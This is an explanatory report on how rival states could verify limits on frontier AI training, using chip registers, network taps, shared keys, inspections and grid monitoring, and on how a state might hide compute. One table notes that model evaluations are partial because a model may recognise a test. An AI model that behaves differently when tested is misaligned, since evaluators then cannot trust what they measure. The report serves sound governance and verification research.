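If someone at the factory had altered 1% of the taps, each laboratory would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Both laboratories would miss a single altered tap 70% of the time, although the saboteur could not choose which building it went to. The comparison also misses any weakness in the approved design, since every tap would share it, which is a good reason to keep the design simple.

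AI chips are far too complicated for this treatment, so under Cankaya's design each side needs to trust only its own processors. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, an introduction to that design, argues that a system between adversaries must be built from the bottom up to allow for distrust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes running confidential computations in a data centre that both sides have verified and installing simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres.

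Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals, A and B, could secure such a place. A would supply the computers and guard them, so that B could not falsify the results. B would control the room around them, block radio signals and search the staff as they left, so that A could not get B's secrets out. Each side would rely on its own people for the protection it cares about most.

### Keys with several holders

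Someone must approve a monitoring device's software, and that person could add a spying function or a blind spot. Cryptographers can split the key that signs the software into shares, so that a signature needs a minimum number of them. Suppose state A holds two of five shares, state B holds two and a neutral state holds one. If a signature needs three shares, either side can approve software over the other's objection with the neutral state's support, but if it needs four, each side has a veto. The Soviet demand for three administrators in 1961 raised the same problem.

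The minimum number of shares could depend on how much damage a mistake would do. A software update that could expose B's secrets should need four shares, and so should an order to switch off chips. An inspection does less damage, so three shares could be enough to authorise one. If it needed four, B could refuse every inspection that might find something.

### Joint research between rivals

American and Chinese engineers could begin developing such devices before their governments agree on any limits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to do this in a way both countries would trust. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, by Chinese and Western researchers, on 24 November 2026. It covers oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, three complementary approaches that seem to correspond roughly to human inspection, cryptographic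 evidence and monitoring hardware.

Shih and colleagues also discuss how to turn broad aims into checkable claims. For example, "B trained no model past 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP without passing the agreed tests" is specific enough to check, unlike "B develops AI safely". They do not present a finished system. Some mechanisms are more mature than others, and arrangements acceptable to both countries would need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The researchers do not speak for their governments, but the paper shows that researchers on both sides can agree on how to describe the problem.

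*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also considers verification suitable for joint work, because a better seal or network tap does little to make a rival's models stronger. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, 25 years after Khrushchev had refused even one inspection.

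*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) proposes an exchange between verification experts and advises starting the technical work even while an agreement seems unlikely. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and argues that developers should not be the only ones to hold them.

### An agency on the nuclear model

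If A and B inspected only each other, other states would have to rely on their reports. An international agency could give every member the same findings, keep one register of chips and employ inspectors who work for neither rival. It could also cover chips in third countries, which B might otherwise rent. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in *AI Frontiers*, argues for inspectors who work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres and can question them, as inspectors do at nuclear plants and banks.

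The IAEA is an imperfect model for an AI agency because most of its inspections take place in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union verified their own arms agreements directly. An AI agency would have to inspect the two leading powers, the United States and China, which is harder than what the IAEA usually does. If it found that either had broken the rules, it could not rely on the UN Security Council to respond, because both countries can veto the council's decisions.

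The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb changes little, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous model. An agency that needed every member's consent to revise its limits could soon be enforcing obsolete ones. Most of the chips it would have to monitor also belong to private companies, which use them for ordinary business.

Supporters can answer some of these objections. The agency could cover only the largest clusters, and its technical staff could revise the limits within boundaries that the members set in advance. A veto over inspections is also avoidable. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a surprise inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so the example shows only that states will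 agree to such a rule in a treaty.

An agency could also leave most inspections to national regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions the Financial Action Task Force as another possible model. Its members assess one another's controls against money laundering, while national authorities supervise the banks. Under this model, B's regulator would inspect B's data centres, and foreign experts would check the regulator. This would expose fewer secrets but give A little protection if B's government were behind the forbidden run. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other's domestic enforcement works.

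For A and B, a small joint body is probably a better start than a worldwide agency, because it would need the consent of two governments instead of nearly 200. Daley describes a technical secretariat, governed by both sides, that would receive a narrow set of records, compare them with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. Other countries with many chips would have to join later, because otherwise B could move the forbidden run to one of them.

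### Spying, control and off switches

Drawing on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why arms control is so rare, Daley warns that the access that reassures one state can also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a war. Better analysis does not solve this problem, because an AI system that detects hidden training in B's power records might also work out when B's developers are preparing a new model or how their data centres could fail.

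A register of data centres could serve as a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues consider this risk tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. To limit spying during visits, Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times.

Verification can also threaten the privacy of people outside the agreement. To let A repeat a sample of B's inference, B has to keep users' questions, which may contain medical or other private information. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data for only a few days, letting large customers keep their own records, and exempting customers who use little computing. But B could use any of these exceptions to hide work. For instance, it could divide a large job among thousands of invented small customers, so A would need to check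 that a sample of these customers are real.

A verification system would also concentrate power. Whoever runs it would know about every large AI project, and a government could use that knowledge against companies or political opponents at home. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that others could misuse verification mechanisms and that research on them could guide evaders. Baker and colleagues would limit the system to large-scale computing and make it reveal as little as possible beyond whether the operator complied.

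The danger is greatest if the same device can stop a chip. Nvidia's statement against kill switches lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use its processors. An agreement on large training clusters would not need to cover those machines, so the list is a better argument against a switch in every chip than against a switch only in data-centre chips. But hospitals and air-traffic controllers may also depend on AI services from B's data centres.

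A and B can avoid much of this risk by using devices that only report, such as network taps. B would also have less reason to refuse them. If A and B want a switch, they could divide its key among several holders so that A cannot use it alone.

### When the evidence is unclear

Most alarms will not prove anything. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is cheating, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of months with cheating and 20% of months without. After one alarm, the chance that B is cheating is

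(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%

B is still probably innocent. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance that B is guilty rises to 52%, and after a third it is 83%. The error rates are invented, but the example shows why A should respond to a first alarm by collecting more evidence. The calculation fails if one fault, such as a bad software update, sets off all three alarms.

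Baker and colleagues describe several responses, from the mildest to the most severe:

| Response | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | B explains the finding | B can delay or lie |
| Focused investigation | A takes larger samples at the suspicious site | It uses staff and equipment |
| More intrusive checks | Tests reveal more, or A's experts read B's code | B may lose secrets |
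| Precautionary pause | B switches off some or all of its chips | B loses valuable computing time |
| Partial penalty | B loses some benefits of the agreement | B may be innocent |

B can complete the forbidden run in about 12 days. If B has a week to answer a letter and another week to prepare for a visit, the run will be over before the inspectors arrive. The agreement should set deadlines in hours or days and specify which alarms trigger an automatic pause. Idle time in a building of 100,000 chips costs about $2.7 million a day, so a three-day pause would cost about $8 million. That is a modest cost for preventing a serious violation, but A could use repeated pauses to slow B even when B is complying. The two sides could discourage this by making A pay for any pause that turns out to be unjustified.

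Someone must also decide what the evidence means. If A decides alone, B can dismiss the verdict as political. A commission with equal numbers from each side may never agree on a verdict. Baker and colleagues still favour a permanent consultative commission, because studies of arms control found that regular meetings of experts help clear up misunderstandings and minor violations. For AI incidents, IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group of government, industry and cybersecurity specialists who would consult each other after an incident and review it.

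The commission could publish a joint account of the facts even if its members disagreed about what those facts meant. Each government would then decide how to respond, but it could not easily invent a violation or ignore one. Daley warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more access. Panda advises against worst-case thinking, and the calculation above supports this, since a government that treated every first alarm as proof would be wrong four times out of five.

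Even clear evidence of a forbidden run may not show who ordered it. A customer may have deceived the company that owns the chips, or the company may have deceived its government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice first. If B's government reports the run promptly, a company probably acted alone. If B's government stays silent, A has some reason to suspect it was involved, although B's regulator may have missed the run.

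### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments discussed limits on AI several times in 2026, but none of the talks has given inspectors the right to enter a rival's data centres. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes planned talks on AI safety as one of the main results of the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories. The institute recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that such measures would let both countries slow down without having to trust each other.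 Amodo develops verification equipment and would benefit from this work, but the employees have no such obvious interest, since a slowdown could cost their companies money.

In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could carry requests for clarification, the mildest response to an unclear finding, but it does not provide findings itself.

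The US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The US government also said that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

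That promise would be especially hard to verify. Harack and colleagues estimate that five years of serious effort could make rules on computing in data centres verifiable, but they expect only limited verification of AI weapons even then. Drones are harder to inspect than data centres, which inspectors can revisit, because drones move around and their software is a military secret.

Four days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. An earlier UN advisory brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), had concluded that developers' own reports cannot replace outside verification. Neither his call nor the brief gives anyone the power to inspect.

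The main obstacle is still each side's incentives. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China, but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President Vance, who was asked about a pause in dangerous AI development and said he did not know whether it would be right, because China might not pause too. Verification could address that concern, but it could not make China accept a permanent disadvantage, which Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects it to refuse. Salib argues that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. Even if the threat worked, China would have to let American inspectors in, and it would have good reason to demand the same access to US data centres.

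## What the mechanisms cover together

Suppose A and B sign their agreement and install everything that engineers have designed for it so far. B declares 1.7 million H100s in 17 buildings of 100,000 each, then tries to carry out the forbidden run in one of them. The checks would proceed like this:

1. B signs a register with the serial number and location of every chip.
2. Inspectors test a random sample of the chips, seal the servers, fit taps and current sensors, and leave cameras behind.
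3. Every day, B sends A a list of its jobs with hashes of the code, data and weights. The taps send hashes of the traffic, and the chips answer location challenges.
4. A picks records at random, and isolated clusters repeat the work behind them. A also compares the hours the jobs took with the hours the chips were available.
5. Just before a declared training run reaches 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, B pauses it and A's evaluators test the model.
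6. If a check fails, A asks for an explanation and takes a larger sample. If that fails too, B has to stop the chips in question.

B declares the forbidden run as inference and uses all the chips in one building, which make up 5.9% of the fleet. If the run produces the same share of the records, about 50 random checks give A a 95% chance of picking at least one false record. At 50 checks a day, A would probably pick one on the first day. If the clusters need a second day to finish checking it and B stops the chips on the third, B will have completed about a quarter of the run.

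This calculation assumes that every check of a false record exposes it, which nobody has shown for a complete system. The mechanisms also serve the four sub-goals unequally:

| What A must establish | Mechanisms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work ran as claimed | Job certificates, re-execution, proofs of inference | Good for inference, weaker for training |
| Declared models have the required properties | Evaluators, comparison of hashes | Partial, because a model may recognise a test |
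| Known data centres do no unreported work | Seals, taps, sensors, compute accounting | Engineers have tested parts but no complete system |
| Nobody has hidden a large amount of computing | The chip register and location checks | Almost none, because both cover only registered chips |

B would therefore do better to leave its declared buildings alone. Nobody seals, taps or challenges a chip that is missing from the register.

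### Chips bought before the agreement

New chips are the easier part of the problem. Since very few companies can make them, A and B could record each one at the factory and track it until inspectors see it destroyed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even under a much stricter computing limit, because nobody can currently build a secret factory for advanced chips. If tracking failed, A and B could still halt production.

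Chips already sold have no such record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's AI computing, had reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. This figure combines two estimates, one based on chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, and the other on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

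China's government may know about smuggled chips and could declare them under an agreement. But if B declared 400,000 of these chips, A could not tell from sales records whether B had kept back none or a million.

This reserve would lose value over time. Chips in constant use last about three years, and newer ones would outperform any that B kept in storage. The reserve would therefore be most dangerous in the first years of an agreement.

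### What satellites can find

Cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from other buildings when seen from above. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large chillers or cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

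These results apply to owners who are not hiding anything. B could put the chips in a mine, inside a factory that already gives off heat, or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the undersea option for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, with 75 to 100 sealed pods connected to the shore by cable, but repairs would be much harder. When Meta used 16,384 H100s to train a model, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, B's cluster would have a fault about every half hour, and technicians could not reach the broken parts.

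Once running, such a cluster would be hard to find. In most coastal waters, the heat would disperse before it noticeably warmed the surface, and an underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to pick it up. Its construction would be easier to notice, since only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables B would need. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary industrial building. That seems right, because B's technicians could walk into either.

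### Many small sites

B could also avoid large sites by using distributed training. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites exchange their changes only occasionally, so they do not need the very fast connections of a single data centre. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculated how many inspections it would take to find such a network in the United States. The smallest sites in the study have 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets an owner keep unregistered.

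With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, which rules out an ordinary house. A commercial building with its own meter would also attract attention, because the chips run all night, when most businesses are closed. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six drew power nearly as steadily as AI chips do.

Electricity companies already look for hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of the network with the total on customers' meters and searched where the two did not match. It cut the theft by more than 80%.

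A careful operator would hide the chips behind the meter of a business that used at least five times as much power. The United States has about 235,000 sites where an operator could hide 16 H100s this way. The table shows how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the hidden sites within two years, the time allowed for the run. The last row extends the calculation to the limit in the draft treaty.

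| Size of the forbidden run | Hidden sites with 16 chips | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2 | About 91,000 |

For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a random search is practical at the limit between A and B. It is still practical if the operator hides small sites behind much larger businesses, which raises the number of inspections for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to about 6,700. Finishing sooner would not help the operator much either, because it would take proportionally more sites.

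Parshall assumes that the inspectors can trust the meters and that the chips use grid power. Both assumptions are reasonable when a government searches for a private company on its own territory, but they fail if B's government runs the hidden sites. B could falsify the readings, so A would have to install its own meters throughout B's grid. In a country the size of the United States, the grid has some 200,000 local supply lines. Even then, B could generate its own power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts.

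### People who know about a hidden site

A hidden project still needs people. In the technical papers on three leading models, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many of the workers who built and maintained the data centres.

Rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using this as a model, with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Intelligence agencies can also monitor hiring, chip rentals and payments. In sting operations, their agents could pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who accepts, or offer to rent chips for one.

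The chance of exposure depends heavily on the number of insiders. If each had a 1% chance of revealing the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure within the year would be 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. The 1% is invented, and B would choose its most loyal staff and watch them closely, so the true chance could be much lower.

AI is also reducing the number of people a project needs. Baker and colleagues expect some human managers and maintenance workers to remain even if AI systems do all the engineering. But a technician who replaces a broken fan may not know what the computer is used for, so they would have much less to reveal than an engineer.

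### Less computing for the same ability

All these methods work less well as the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls. Parshall cites an estimate that better algorithms currently cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in five years, and 16 H100s could train it in about a year. Under a treaty that also restricted AI research, the assumed factor is 1.5 a year. The same model would still take 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after five years, which is close to the point where random inspections become very expensive.

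Better chips have a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site in five years would provide as much computing as 100,000 H100s, ten times as much as today, and be no easier to see.

Restricting research would slow the first trend, but research is harder to detect than training. About half of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the computing power of fewer than eight H100s to develop, according to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Clusters that small are effectively undetectable. But developers need more computing power to find out which ideas work at full scale, so verifiers could detect some of the later experiments under a treaty.

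Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent violations indefinitely at a fixed amount of computing. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, giving governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. This aim is more modest than a permanent ban and better suited to the available tools.

### Six layers of verification

No single tool covers every way to cheat, so Baker and colleagues combine several in six layers. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms meant to serve all four sub-goals on its own.

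| Layer | Evidence from known sites | Protection against hidden sites |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed certificates for each job | Chips that refuse forbidden work |
| Network taps | Traffic that does or does not match the declared jobs | Sealed servers that refuse forbidden work |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements, combined with re-execution | Records of each chip from factory to destruction |
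| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Reports from staff |
| Interviews | Contradictions and admissions | Contradictions and admissions |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages and informants | Intercepted messages and informants |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is fair at known sites, at least for the technical layers. A flaw in B's chips would not disable a current sensor, and an engineer who kept quiet would not change the traffic on a cable.

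The mechanisms together are much less convincing for hidden sites. Chips that B bought before the agreement have no lock that stops forbidden work, and A may have no reliable record of where they went. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that locks help only after someone has found the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters by other means. To find old, hidden chips, A would therefore depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, all of which become weaker if B limits the project to a few loyal people in a closed building.

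### When several checks fail together

Suppose A uses three checks, each of which misses 20% of violations. If the misses are independent, all three fail together in

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of cases. Now add a 5% chance that one fault disables all three. The chance that A misses a violation becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%

which is about seven times as high. Doubling the number of checks to six would reduce it only to 5.0%, if the same fault could disable them all. Halving the chance of the shared fault would reduce it to 3.3% with the original three. Once A has a few reasonably good checks, it gains more from removing shared faults than from adding another check.

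Wasil and colleagues compare combined methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. A fault shared by all the methods is a hole through every slice, and B will look for one. If B finds it, the chance of a miss is 100% for as long as the fault lasts.

If A checks B's work by repeating it on the same type of chip from the same supplier, a backdoor in the chip could falsify both the original result and the check. Baker and colleagues suggest having B convert its code so that it also runs on hardware A trusts. The two results would then have to agree approximately, which would leave a backdoor much less room to alter the result undetected.

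The signatures on chip reports, job lists, test results and the register may also all rely on the same elliptic curve. A state that broke the curve could forge all of them, unless A required a second kind of signature as well.

The most dangerous fault the mechanisms share may be a false chip register. A uses the register to choose which chips to inspect, which chips should answer location challenges, and how many chip-hours B had available. A chip missing from the register escapes all these checks. False entries are also a problem. The relabelled servers in the Super Micro case are one example, and there may be another. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Allen quotes a report that smugglers attached copied serial numbers to other machines before an inspection. A therefore needs to check the register against a second source, such as the chipmakers' production records,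 as well as test the chips themselves.

Even systems designed to back each other up can share parts. Harack and colleagues propose two ways to verify computing without exposing secrets. One uses confidential computing in existing chips, and the other uses new devices in the network. They describe the two as independent because each gets its evidence from different hardware, but both send that evidence to a neutral data centre that A and B secure together. If B compromised that data centre, it could falsify the results of both.

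A and B could look for such weaknesses before they rely on the system. They could list the supplier, keys, reference data and people involved in each check, and see which appear in more than one. A team of attackers could then try to defeat one check and record which others still raised an alarm. The results would give A and B some evidence to use in place of the invented 5%.

### The Oxford study

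Harack and colleagues, in a study led from the University of Oxford, asked which agreements would remain verifiable under unfavourable conditions. They assumed that:

- developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss;
- algorithms may improve rapidly;
- armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work;
- treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

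The first finding is that many agreements can be verified without speculative technology. States could already verify some agreements to share knowledge or pool resources, and rules on computing in data centres could become verifiable within a few years. The second finding is that such verification is much less likely to be possible for weapons and other mobile devices. The third is that research and policy work done now can make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

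According to the study, monitoring devices outside the chip would probably be the quickest to prepare, perhaps in as little as several months of focused work. New security features inside AI chips would take several years.

These time estimates are less cautious than the assumptions suggest. All four concern the future of AI and what treaties will demand of it, and none allows for a tap being harder to build than expected or for B finding a way around it. Harack and colleagues say that the difficulty, cost and time of installing the network devices at scale are largely unknown. Several months is therefore plausible for a working device but not for a complete system that a state has seriously tried to defeat.

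The first two assumptions also make hidden computing harder to find, because a violation would then need fewer chips and smaller sites. The study relies largely on satellites and intelligence to check whether declarations are complete, and these methods lose the most effectiveness as sites shrink. Its optimistic conclusions about data centres apply mainly to those that A already knows about.

### Readiness at the end of 2026

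In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed research problems that must be solved before the technical layers can withstand a state, and progress on them has since been uneven.

| Problem | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checking that a finished chip matches its design | Not solved, even for older chips |
| Recognising disguised code and data | No reliable method |
| Building network taps | Tests of components only |
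| Securing a computing cluster jointly | Detailed designs |
| Detecting undeclared work with sensors | Promising results from one chip and one small model |
| Making server enclosures that resist tampering | In development |

*AViD Workshop 2026*, the report on the May meeting of verification researchers, reaches similar conclusions. Many approaches were not ready for use at scale. Confidential computing was typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The report says signed statements from the chips are probably not enough on their own against a state that controls the data centre, and recommends combining them with measurements from outside.

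Zero-knowledge proofs have advanced faster. At the same meeting, researchers thought real-time proofs of inference for leading models were becoming plausible in the coming years. Less than six months later, Anthropic presented FlashProve, although producing a proof still takes far more computing than producing the answer. A well-funded team might also solve other problems on the list quickly. But FlashProve does not help find a hidden data centre, and its rapid development is little guide to how long it takes to manufacture and install millions of devices.

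If A and B signed an agreement in January 2027, they could probably start counting chips, interviewing staff and rewarding whistleblowers within the year. Taps and sensors might follow in 2028 if the engineering went well, and protected chips could make up much of the fleet in the early 2030s. Until the taps worked, A would have to accept more uncertainty about B's data centres or insist that B switch off the chips A could not check.

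States can start keeping production records before there is an agreement. Harack and colleagues recommend that states expand their tracking of AI chips and the machines that make them now, beginning alone or in small groups. Every chip that leaves a factory unrecorded adds to the stock that A would later have to look for with satellites, power meters and informants.
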